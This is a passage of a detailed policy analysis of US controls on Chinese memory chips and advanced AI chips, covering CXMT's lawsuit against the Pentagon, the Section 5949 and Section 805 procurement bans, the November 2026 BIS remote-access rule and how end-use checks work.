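Demand from AI data centres has made memory scarce. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) reports that DRAM prices rose by more than 50 percent in one quarter of 2026 and had roughly quadrupled since the previous autumn. By August, Apple, Dell and HP were all evaluating CXMT's chips. CXMT was trying to use the shortage to expand overseas (Wang, 2026, *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*).

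Apple asked the Commerce Department early in the summer for an assurance that BIS would not add CXMT to the Entity List. It said it would use CXMT's chips in products sold in China. A listing would not forbid Apple to buy the chips, but CXMT would find it much harder to obtain American equipment, spare parts and software, and might then fail to deliver what it had promised. Every technical exchange between the two companies' engineers would also require a licence. Apple was asking for protection of its supply, and perhaps for some political cover.

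On 14 August Lutnick told The Wall Street Journal that the administration was "not in favor" of American companies using Chinese memory and that he had told Apple so plainly. He did not name a rule that Apple would break by buying it. Khan would not confirm that Apple was testing the chips and said only that the shortage forced the company to consider all options.

A commerce secretary's disapproval can discourage purchases even when no rule forbids them. Apple needs the Commerce Department's goodwill on tariffs and other matters, and a company is unlikely to design a phone around a supplier that BIS might soon list. The threat of listing CXMT may therefore discourage purchases from it more than YMTC's actual listing, at least in law, has discouraged purchases from YMTC. It is hard to tell how large the effect has been, because Apple has not published how much it buys from each supplier and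 might have rejected the chips over quality or price.

### Three requests from the House

In July two members of Congress asked Lutnick for something firmer. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, wrote to him on 14 July, and the committee published the letter two days later. The title of its announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026), continues with a call to hold firm on the "Chinese Memory Chips Ban". There was no such ban on private purchases, and the letter's three requests amount to an admission of this:

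1. BIS should tighten the restrictions on YMTC and speed up a formal review with a view to listing CXMT.
2. The government should prohibit US persons and companies from buying memory from YMTC, CXMT or any firm on the Entity List or the Pentagon's list, for use in AI systems, data centres, federal information technology or critical infrastructure.
3. The United States should work with South Korea, Japan, the European Union and other partners to keep the two companies out of allied supply chains.

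The first request would affect purchases only indirectly, by making it harder for the two companies to expand. Only the second would change the law for buyers, and it mentions data centres but not phones or laptops. Unless officials read "AI systems" very broadly, Apple could go on buying CXMT memory for iPhones sold in China, the purchase that alarmed the two lawmakers.

The wording also refers to buying "from" the named firms, so it is unclear whether it covers a server maker that buys a memory module containing CXMT chips from an unlisted company in Shenzhen. A regulator would have to settle the question, because most buyers get their memory this way.

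The letter's three requests include no measure at the border, although Shilov (2026), in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*, describes the letter as a demand to ban imports. Unlike an import ban, a ban on certain purchases by US companies could apply to an American firm buying in Singapore, but it would not stop a foreign firm from shipping CXMT memory to a shop in Ohio.

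### The Pentagon's list and the lawsuit

The letter cites CXMT's place on the Section 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, published under a 2021 defence act. Crowell & Moring's *DoD is Making its List, and Checking it Twice* explains that the list by itself prohibits nothing. Other laws attach consequences to being listed, chiefly for companies that want to sell to the Pentagon.

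The Pentagon's list grew from 134 companies in January 2025 to 188 in June 2026, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Pentagon added CXMT in January 2025. In February 2026 it published a notice removing the company, then withdrew the notice the same day. In June it issued a new list that included CXMT. Global Times calls this a formal relisting, while Evertiq writes that the Pentagon kept the company on the list. Evertiq's version is probably closer to the legal position, because withdrawing the February notice left the 2025 designation in place.

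CXMT sued on 28 August in the federal district court in Washington, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). The defendants are the Defense Department, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and two of his officials. CXMT argues that the designation was arbitrary, lacked evidence and denied it due process. It said in a statement that it makes its chips "for civilian and commercial use, not for military use", according to The News International's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese Military Company' blacklist designation* (2026). It also points out that the chips follow the ordinary JEDEC specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*.

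The JEDEC point is good evidence about the product but weaker evidence about the company, because a firm with military ties may sell only standard parts. A standard memory chip works equally well in a school laptop and a missile-testing laboratory. The court has to decide something closer to the question about the company. *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), a repost of a South China Morning Post story, quotes Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai. He said the case would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or its state-asset regulator are enough for the label. He also thought recent rulings involving the lidar maker Hesai, the drone maker DJI and the biotech firm WuXi AppTec showed judges willing to examine the government's evidence.

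The February reversal may help CXMT in the litigation, since the Pentagon was at one point prepared to publish the company's removal and CXMT can ask why. The episode may equally have been a clerical or diplomatic accident. The Pentagon declines to comment on the case, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Winning in court would free CXMT from the Pentagon's purchasing ban, which depends on the list, but a second, wider purchasing law would still apply because Congress named CXMT in it. BIS could also add CXMT to the Entity List immediately afterward, using its own standard of evidence.

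### How a memory chip loses its maker's name

All these measures are easiest to apply when the product in front of the buyer says CXMT or YMTC on it. Often it doesn't. A memory maker produces round silicon wafers, each with hundreds of dies on it, and several companies may handle a die before it reaches a user:

1. **The chipmaker** packages some dies itself and prints its own name and part number on them. It sells others as wafers or bare dies.
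2. **A module maker** buys the bare dies, has them packaged and tested, and may mark the packages with its own code. It solders several chips to a small board to make a memory module, or combines flash with a controller chip to make a solid-state drive.
3. **A brand** sells the module or drive. The brand may belong to the module maker or to another company.
4. **An assembler** fits it into a laptop or server. Assemblers like to approve several interchangeable modules for one model, so that a shortage of one does not stop the line. Two laptops with the same model number may therefore hold dies from different makers.
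5. **A distributor** sells the finished machine, and the invoice names the machine.

The chipmaker's name can disappear without any of these companies hiding anything. The industry standardised memory so that buyers would not need to care who made it, which is very convenient in ordinary times.

A DRAM module usually carries a small extra chip that stores codes identifying the companies that made the module and the dies, and software can read them. But the module maker writes those codes, so they are only its own declaration. A laboratory can open the package and compare the die with known designs, as TechInsights did with Huawei's processor. This gives strong evidence about the unit tested, but other batches may differ because a manufacturer can change the memory in a product without changing the product's name. For a large buyer, the most practical method is still to ask the supplier, who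 may need to ask another company.

The Lexar brand began in California in the 1990s and later belonged to Micron, the largest American memory maker. In 2017 Micron sold it to Longsys, a Shenzhen module maker that buys chips from several manufacturers to make drives and memory cards. In 2023 reviewers found YMTC flash inside Lexar's NM790 solid-state drive. Longsys was therefore selling a listed firm's chips to consumers under a formerly American brand within about a year of the listing.

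This is good evidence about that model at that time, but tells us little about other Lexar products. It is not evidence of a violation. Longsys was YMTC's customer, and a customer is allowed to buy YMTC's chips for the same reason that Apple is. Longsys bought Lexar five years before BIS listed YMTC, so the purchase may have had nothing to do with export controls. Manufacturers commonly buy a known brand to help them sell abroad.

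Screening the names Lexar and Longsys against the Entity List, though, won't help a buyer avoid YMTC's chips, because the listed company is their supplier. Even the suspended Affiliates Rule would make no difference, because a listed firm's customer is not its affiliate.

### Section 5949: a ban that follows the chip

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal year 2023 will prohibit federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips from YMTC, CXMT or SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker. The ban also covers the three firms' subsidiaries, affiliates and successors, so changing a firm's name or setting up a new company would do little to avoid it. The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce can add other firms that they find are owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to the government of China or another country of concern.

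*Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) gives the details. The FAR Council, made up of the agencies responsible for federal purchasing rules, published this proposal in February and took comments until 20 April. It does not seem to have issued a final rule yet.

The proposed ban would cover any product that contains a covered chip, even if the chip is inside a component. An agency couldn't buy the NM790 because it contains YMTC flash, regardless of its brand or who owns that brand. The ban has no minimum value, so it would apply even to a single memory stick bought with a government card. For critical systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons, it would also cover products that use other products containing the chips. The council's example is a ground station that controls a drone with a covered chip in it.

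The proposal also defines an electronic service as any service that uses electronic products. A cloud company that rents computing to a federal agency would therefore probably have to keep CXMT memory out of the servers it uses for that contract. It could still install CXMT memory in servers for private customers, even in the same building.

A supplier must make a "reasonable inquiry" before it bids, but it doesn't need an outside audit. By bidding, it certifies that it has made the inquiry and will not provide covered chips, except any it discloses. If it doesn't know where the chips came from, it must require its own suppliers to inquire and certify, and they may have to ask theirs. It can rely on their answers in good faith unless it has reason to doubt them.

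The council's own cost estimates suggest that these inquiries would be shallow. It allows about twelve hours a year for each of 45,900 main contractors and four hours for each of 229,500 suppliers, at $380 a supplier. That is enough to send some emails and file the replies, but it would not cover opening a chip package to examine what is inside.

The council considered asking for a hardware bill of materials, a list of every part and its maker, but decided against it because few electronics companies use such lists and the cost would be high. It left open the possibility of requiring one later. For now, the result depends on each supplier asking the next, down to the module maker that bought the dies, and on that company answering honestly. The procurement rule would thus depend on much the same kind of statement that BIS has told foundries not to rely on, though it gives companies a reason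 to be candid. A company that finds a covered chip in another firm's product and reports it in time is protected from civil liability. If it made the product itself, it must also show a documented effort to find and remove such chips. The proposal gives contractors 72 hours to report, while the statute would allow up to 60 days.

The exceptions are broad at first. Agencies may keep equipment they already have and continue buying spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt for another year, until 23 December 2028. After that, an agency head can grant waivers of up to two years at a time if no compliant product is available at an affordable price and the waiver would not compromise critical national security interests. Agencies might need many such waivers during a memory shortage.

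Private buyers can still buy the chips. *Decoupling Chinese Chips*, in the National Law Review, recalls that it was unclear at first whether the law would also stop federal contractors from using them in their own businesses, as an earlier law does with Huawei's telecoms equipment. The council proposes to allow such use, so a contractor could run its payroll on computers with CXMT memory and sell products containing it to customers other than the federal government.

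In practice, the law could affect sales it doesn't cover. The council estimates that redesigning a product to remove covered chips costs between $150,000 and $500,000. A server maker that has paid this once may prefer to sell the same compliant machine to all its customers rather than keep two versions and risk mixing them up. Apple's position is different because its phones for the Chinese market are already a separate business.

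### Section 805: a Pentagon ban without the components

Section 805 of the following year's defence act gives the Section 1260H list some legal effect. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign, renew or extend contracts with a company on the list or with any company under its control. From 30 June 2027 it must also stop buying products and services that include goods or services from these companies, even when another company sells them. Neither rule applies to contracts signed before it takes effect.

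Section 805 uses control as its test for affiliates, borrowed from the rules on foreign investment in the United States, while BIS uses ownership of 50 percent of shares. Section 805 could therefore cover a company that a listed firm directs through a large minority stake, even though the Affiliates Rule would not. Wifcon's *Prohibition of the Department of Defense Procurement* reproduces the statute's text.

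However, the bans do not apply to components, which removes most of their effect on memory chips. JD Supra explains that the exemption covers components bought both separately and as part of an end product. A Pentagon office could therefore buy an American laptop with CXMT memory in it without breaching Section 805, in 2026 or in 2028. The second stage does cover finished goods, such as a complete product that a listed company made and a distributor resells. CXMT mostly makes components, so this ban affects it much less than the list's name suggests.

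The statute does not prescribe a certificate for suppliers to sign and leaves the details to Pentagon regulations. A company that needs more time can request a waiver by providing a compelling justification and a plan for phasing out the listed firms' goods. Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge of industrial policy and one of the defendants in CXMT's lawsuit, has advised contractors not to wait until 2027 to request one, according to Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026).

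| Measure | Start date | Affiliates | Chips inside other products | Supplier's certificate | Who may still buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC's Entity List entry | December 2022 | Separate companies not covered | Purchases not restricted | None | Everyone |
| Section 805, direct contracts | 30 June 2026 | Companies under the listed firm's control | Exempt | None in the statute | Everyone except the Pentagon |
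| Section 805, indirect purchases | 30 June 2027 | Same | Exempt | None in the statute | Everyone except the Pentagon |
| Section 5949 (proposed rule) | 23 December 2027 | Subsidiaries, affiliates and successors | Covered | Reasonable inquiry, and no covered chips beyond those disclosed | Everyone except federal agencies |
| Purchase ban in the House letter | Not adopted | Firms on either list | Unclear | Not specified | Buyers for phones, laptops and other uses not named |

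No import ban on the two companies' memory appears to be in force, which is presumably why Senator Cotton was still asking for one in November. A ban covering only loose chips and modules would still let the same memory into the country inside other goods, such as a laptop assembled in Vietnam. If the ban extended to those goods, customs officers would have to rely on declarations from companies that may not know whose memory their products contain.

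### Scarce memory and a state-backed supplier

The argument for letting companies buy from CXMT is that memory is scarce and expensive, and standard chips from a fourth large supplier relieve the pressure on the other three. Each CXMT chip in a phone sold in Shanghai leaves a Korean or American one for another buyer. Apple's offer to keep the chips in China also removes most of the worry about Western users' data. On this view, a wider ban would raise prices for American buyers while CXMT sold the same chips to their Chinese competitors.

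Akhter, a data-centre lawyer at Microsoft who writes in a personal capacity, accepts much of this and thinks it misses the point. A memory chip need not contain a back door to be a problem. Memory plants cost enormous sums, and a manufacturer survives by selling in huge volumes through good years and bad. If Apple tests and approves CXMT's chips, other buyers will trust them, and a company with state money behind it becomes a worldwide competitor. He adds that Apple already depends on China to a degree that has let Beijing put pressure on it, and that it has been moving production to India and Vietnam for that reason. He wants the government to refuse any assurance and put CXMT on the Entity List. (He notes that Microsoft gains from cheap memory, so his position runs against his employer's short-term interest.)

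The House letter goes further, asserting that every purchase by an American company "will directly subsidize" the Chinese military's development of memory technology. The public evidence does not support a claim that strong. The Pentagon has officially judged that CXMT has military ties, but CXMT disputes the designation in court, and even a company with such ties may spend its revenue on a new plant for phone memory. Akhter's argument is better because it does not depend on this claim.

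The shortage weakens the case for a ban. Prices are four times what they were, so CXMT can presumably sell nearly everything it makes, with or without Apple, and a refusal by American companies would cost it little revenue this year. It would lose their approval and the long contracts that may follow, which will be worth most when memory is plentiful again and buyers can choose. A ban would therefore hurt CXMT mainly after the shortage, but most of the ban's cost would come during it.

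Listing CXMT would also work against both sides' hopes for cheaper memory in the meantime. Apple could still buy CXMT's chips, but CXMT would find it harder to expand, so fewer chips would be available. Akhter proposes building more capacity in allied countries, and the House letter similarly argues for protecting American and allied manufacturers, but new memory plants take years to build. The FAR Council's timetable reflects this difficulty by allowing even the federal government to keep buying these chips until the end of 2028 where no alternative exists.

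## The November 2026 rule: control by country, parent company and remote access

Unlike every measure against YMTC and CXMT, the rule that BIS put into effect on 19 November 2026, four days before it listed Megaspeed, mostly does not rely on naming companies. Even if the buyer is not on the Entity List, an advanced AI chip may now need a licence because of the country it is going to, where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, or which customers will use the computing power.

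The 132-page text is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department co-wrote this rule, complained during the dispute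 over listing Megaspeed that Commerce controlled the drafting.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. But the law firm Wiley describes the rule as long-awaited, and officials are unlikely to have drafted its 132 pages in a week. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

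### The parent company test and the May 2026 guidance

The parent company test dates from 17 November 2023, when BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Country Group D:5 consists of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Iran and North Korea. The requirement applies even when the company is abroad, so a Shanghai group's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence for a chip that a Singaporean-owned firm there could buy without one.

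Sellers later became unsure whether this requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring (2026) trace the confusion to the AI Diffusion Rule, which in January 2025 moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the EAR and made it part of a worldwide licensing system. That May, BIS said it would not enforce the rule, which left it unclear whether the older requirement was still in force.

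BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, that sales to companies with a parent in D:5 or Macau still required a licence, wherever the companies themselves were. The guidance left out a somewhat less powerful class of chips, but Baker McKenzie, another law firm, points out that the same requirement covers them because it had never changed.

The year of doubt may have mattered a good deal. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips sellers had exported in the meantime. Greenberg Traurig, also a law firm, notes that companies may have broken the rules by accident because the whole industry was confused. A seller that shipped to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in late 2025 could have had some reason to believe it needed no licence.

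BIS did not try to get those chips back. It told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could keep using, storing and servicing their hardware "until further notice". BIS did not define "bona fide operator" (Holland & Knight, 2026) and gave no end date, so operators could not be sure whether the assurance applied to them or how long it would last.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on some chip sales to China, but kept a presumption of denial under this test for companies outside China whose parent is headquartered there. A Chinese group may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore. This makes more sense if BIS is worried about hardware in places where it has less say over the buyer than if it aims to keep chips out of China.

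### Headquarters or half the shares

The suspended Affiliates Rule instead tests whether listed parties own at least 50 percent of a company. Each test covers some companies that the other misses.

Apex is the one Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that BIS listed. The ownership test does not cover any other, because Alibaba itself is not listed, but the headquarters test does, because the ultimate parent is in China.

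Suppose BIS has listed a Turkish trading company that owns 60 percent of a distributor in Poland. The ownership test would cover the distributor, but the headquarters test does not, because no company in the chain is based in an embargoed country.

The headquarters test applies only to advanced chips and the computers that contain them, so Alibaba's subsidiary can still buy ordinary servers, cables and software. The Polish distributor, by contrast, would need a licence for whatever its owner's entry covers, which may be every item subject to the EAR.

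Once a seller knows a company's shareholders, the 50 percent test is simple arithmetic, but identifying the ultimate parent is harder. In its summary of the November rule, BIS gives no percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent. A Chinese company with 40 percent of the shares might well control a firm whose other owners are many small shareholders, while one with half of a joint venture might share control with a Japanese partner. BIS tells sellers to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the embargoed countries. This seems broader than the parent test requires, since sellers must ask about Chinese shareholders who may turn out not to be parents.

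Both tests can miss a company whose top holding firm is in Singapore and belongs to a few private individuals. C4ADS ran into this problem when it tried to find out who owned Megaspeed. Neither test would have affected Nvidia's sales to Aivres, which took place inside California.

### Chips bound for five countries

The November rule makes the owner's identity much less important for advanced chips going to certain countries. Sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within one of those countries, now requires a licence even if the buyer is entirely local. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also restored older licence requirements for three broader groups of countries, including D:5.

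The licence requirement for the five countries has one large exclusion. It does not apply if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. An American cloud company can still equip its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence. The seller's nationality does not matter, so Aivres, a Californian company, would now need a licence to ship Blackwell servers to a Malaysian-owned cloud company.

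The exclusion comes with a reporting duty. Stan writes that American companies are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, which suggests that the recipient files them. The law firm Morrison Foerster places the duty on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor, which is more specific and probably right. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has posted instructions for these reports on its website and warns that they may change. If sellers file honestly, BIS should get an ongoing record of the chips it allowed through without a licence.

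### Renting more than 12 million TPP

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent access to chips they could not buy. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by Wiley, concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from serving customers in countries where shipping the chips required a licence. This was the legal basis for deals like Indosat's with INF Tech.

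The new § 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the sender knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. The data centre itself can be in any country. Johnson incorrectly describes the rule as a restriction on data centres located in embargoed countries.

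"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. According to Nvidia's published figures, an H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. If the aggregate is simply the sum of the chips' TPPs, the threshold is about 760 H100s, or a little over four of the GB200 racks that Indosat bought.

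INF Tech's 32 racks would be nearly eight times the threshold. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is listed, rented two servers with 16 H200s in January. Those would be about 2 percent of the threshold, wherever they were located. The rule is thus aimed at companies that train or run large models. TPP also measures speed rather than hours of use, so a customer could presumably rent 700 H100s all year without crossing the threshold.

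An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's work between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate.

It is less clear whether computing provided to several Chinese customers is added together when applying the threshold. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as computing provided to "companies", while Wiley describe it as computing provided to "an entity". If BIS counts each customer separately, a large data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without needing a licence under this provision. Morrison Foerster recommend that the industry comment on how the counting works.

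Four further provisions affect how far the control extends:

- **Indirect access.** The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a company, directly or indirectly. A Chinese company that rents through a Singaporean middleman is still covered, if the sender knows about it.
- **Built-in chips.** A re-exporter cannot rely on the usual minimum share of US content. A US-origin chip stays covered after somebody builds it into a foreign server.
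- **Change of use.** If a data centre starts to provide significant computing to such a company after delivery, that change can itself require a licence.
- **Recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see.

The exception for recommender systems could be large. Alibaba, which runs online shops, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, both reportedly rent computing power on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. BIS reasons that recommender systems pose less of a threat to national security, which seems fair, but the chips that run them can also train language models. To rely on the exception safely, an operator would have to know what its customer runs, and many cloud companies promise not to monitor that.

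The rule also covers data centres that were already serving Chinese companies before November, though on different terms. Those that want to continue have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to restrict their future chip deliveries, which matters to an operator that buys new chips every year, but much less to one that plans to run its present machines until they wear out.

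BIS reviews licence applications case by case when the chips will be used remotely, but applies a presumption of denial when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary tries to buy them. Although the rule was written to bring the treatment of renting and owning closer together, a Chinese company may still find it easier to rent chips than to own them.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

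Suppose a server maker in California sells servers containing 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian-owned data centre, which rents all of them to a company headquartered in Shanghai. The rental totals about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold. The recommender exception does not apply, and no one in the chain is on the Entity List.

| Step | Who must apply for a licence | What that party must know |
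|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells the chips to the server maker in California | Nobody | Nothing about the later tenant, if Nvidia has no sign of a planned violation |
| The server maker ships to Malaysia | The server maker, because of the country | What the servers contain and where they are going |
| The server maker also knows about the tenant | The server maker, because of the use as well | That the computing will exceed the threshold and that the tenant's parent is in China |
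| The data centre signs the tenant only after delivery | The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer | Where the tenant's parent is, and how much computing it will get |
| The tenant logs in from Shanghai | Nobody | Whether somebody earlier in the chain broke the rules |

In the second row, the server maker needs a licence even if it knows nothing about the data centre's customers. This is the main practical change for a seller. Under the Entity List alone, the server maker could have checked the Malaysian company's name, found no match and shipped the servers.

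"Knowledge" in the third row has its usual broad meaning under the EAR. A server maker that helped find the tenant, as Aivres reportedly did for Indosat, could hardly claim that it lacked this knowledge.

In the fourth row, the Malaysian operator must apply for a US licence before it takes on the customer, even though it operates entirely within Malaysia and moves no hardware. This holds even if it bought the machines second-hand and had no part in the original export. The tenant in the last row does not need a licence because it receives no chips, but it could still breach General Prohibition 10 if it used machines that it knew had been supplied unlawfully.

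If the data centre were in Japan, the second row would not apply. The server maker would need a licence only if it knew about the tenant, which would depend on how carefully it asked.

### A Singapore buyer that will not name its owners

The same server maker now receives an order from a private company in Singapore. The buyer says the servers are for its own use and declines to name its owners.

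The server maker must apply for a licence simply because the servers are going to Singapore. It can't use the exclusion for American companies, since it has no evidence that the buyer's ultimate parent is in the United States. It must also investigate the buyer's ownership, because a parent in China would be a second reason to require a licence and would probably lead to a refusal.

If the investigation can't establish who owns an unlisted buyer of ordinary goods, the seller has a red flag and must decide what to do. Here BIS decides, and it can ask for the shareholders' names and refuse the licence if it doesn't get them. It doesn't have to establish that the owners are Chinese.

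If BIS grants the licence and the Singapore company later wants to resell the servers in Singapore or send them to Malaysia, the company itself must apply. It needs to know who the new user is and where that user's parent company is. If it keeps the servers and starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it must apply as the operator.

These requirements still depend on honest answers, since a buyer could name a false owner and BIS would have to notice. The two H200 buyers whose registered addresses turned out to be empty offices had already been through a licence review. The November rule also changes nothing for basic servers with chips below the performance limits.

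### Objections and answers

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the choice of countries, the government's ability to enforce the rule and the cost of complying with it. Fuller criticism will probably come in the public comments, which companies have until January to file.

BIS says it chose the five countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Megaspeed case supports this for Southeast Asia. Brazil is harder to explain, because it does not appear in the best-known investigations and BIS's summary gives no separate reason for including it. India is not one of the five, although C4ADS found records of restricted chips passing through it on their way to China.

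Trade could also shift to countries outside the five. The government can partly address this, because the Secretary of Commerce can add countries and the tests for parent companies and remote use already apply everywhere. But a front company in a sixth country faces only those two tests, and it can hide the facts they depend on. Commerce would have to notice the shift before adding the country, and a similar delay hampers the Entity List.

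The licence requirement burdens many buyers who have done nothing suspicious. A Brazilian hospital group or a Thai university that wants advanced chips must wait for a licence, while an American company in the same city does not have to. The exclusion protects much of American cloud companies' business and gives them an advantage over local competitors. BIS could defend the exclusion by arguing that it can investigate and punish American companies more easily, but a Malaysian operator may see it as protection for American firms.

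Enforcement is difficult because someone has to read every application and monthly report. A licence requirement shifts some of the work to the seller, who must describe the buyer before shipping. But BIS does not learn from the licence what a data centre's customers do afterwards. If an operator in Johor quietly signs a Chinese tenant, the deal creates no customs record.

The government has responded to this largely with a threat. Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also add individual companies to the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them, so naming companies remains the fallback when the broader controls fail. Eight days after BIS released the rule, Malaysia advised its data centres to avoid Megaspeed and the other newly listed firms.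 The threat may have prompted that advice, but the listing itself could equally explain it.

Singapore said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). On 17 November, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China has already shown with rare earths that it can back such a warning with economically damaging measures.

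### The Remote Access Security Act

For most of 2026, supporters of tighter controls argued that BIS could not regulate rented computing without a new law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers but does not explicitly mention remote access, as the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) pointed out. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, repeated in June that BIS lacked this authority.

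The Remote Access Security Act would supply that authority. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, 369 to 22. The bill would extend export controls to remote access where the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie. BIS could then license remote access itself and penalise unlicensed access, as Mondaq explains. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, stressed in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) that the bill would not impose any new control by itself; BIS would still have to write one.

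The bill was pending in the Senate in September, according to Asia Times, and it does not seem to have passed since. BIS then issued a remote access rule without it.

The rule requires a licence for sending a chip to somebody who will rent it out in a certain way, but does not directly require one for the renting itself. BIS has long restricted exports because of what the recipient will do with them, for example in weapons programmes, so its authority over new shipments looks fairly secure. The claim by the bill's supporters was reasonable if they meant only that BIS could not regulate remote use itself, but too broad if they meant that it could do nothing about such use.

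BIS's case is weaker when no chip moves. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after delivery, BIS treats this as a change in the chips' end use, and therefore as a transfer. An operator could reply that the end use has not changed, because the chips were used to provide rented computing before and still are. It could also cite BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows those opinions but does not entirely overturn them.

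The rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely are even more contentious, and Morrison Foerster describes a series of them as "contestable". If BIS means that some of those arrangements were unlawful when the companies made them, it will have to explain why operators should not have relied on its published advice. The 90-day deadline avoids part of this problem, because BIS can restrict a data centre's future imports without establishing that its present business is illegal.

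The Remote Access Security Act would still make a practical difference. BIS describes the November control as covering shipments and transfers to overseas data centres, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to be outside it. An American cloud company exports nothing when it installs a server in the United States. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access by foreign persons to any item subject to the EAR. That includes everything physically in the United States, so BIS could require a licence for a user in Shanghai to log in, wherever the server was.

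## Checking the hardware after sale: inspections, prosecutions and the Chip Security Act

A licence application states what a buyer has promised to do with its chips. To check whether the buyer kept that promise, BIS can send an inspector, ask the seller for its records, or rely on tips from insiders. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would add evidence from the chips themselves.

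### How an end-use check works

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check: a pre-licence check before it approves a sale, and a post-shipment verification after the goods arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure in five steps:

1. **Choosing a target.** A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for shipments or buyers that look risky.
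2. **Arranging the visit.** The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually based at a US embassy, works with the embassy and the host government to set a date.
3. **Inspecting.** The officer visits the place where the goods should be, checks that the buyer can account for them and is using them as declared, and collects evidence.
4. **Recording.** The officer recommends a rating, and a supervisor decides on it. "Favourable" means that the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" that there are signs of a breach, and "unverified" that the officer could not complete the check.
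5. **Following up.** After an unfavourable check, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead. After an unverified one, the company goes on the same watch list and may go on the public Unverified List.

American officers have no right to enter a building in another country, so they need cooperation from the host government and the company. Singapore officers, for example, took part in the June 2025 check on Megaspeed. A company that keeps the officers out gets an unverified rating, which can hinder its future purchases, but BIS still does not learn where the chips are.

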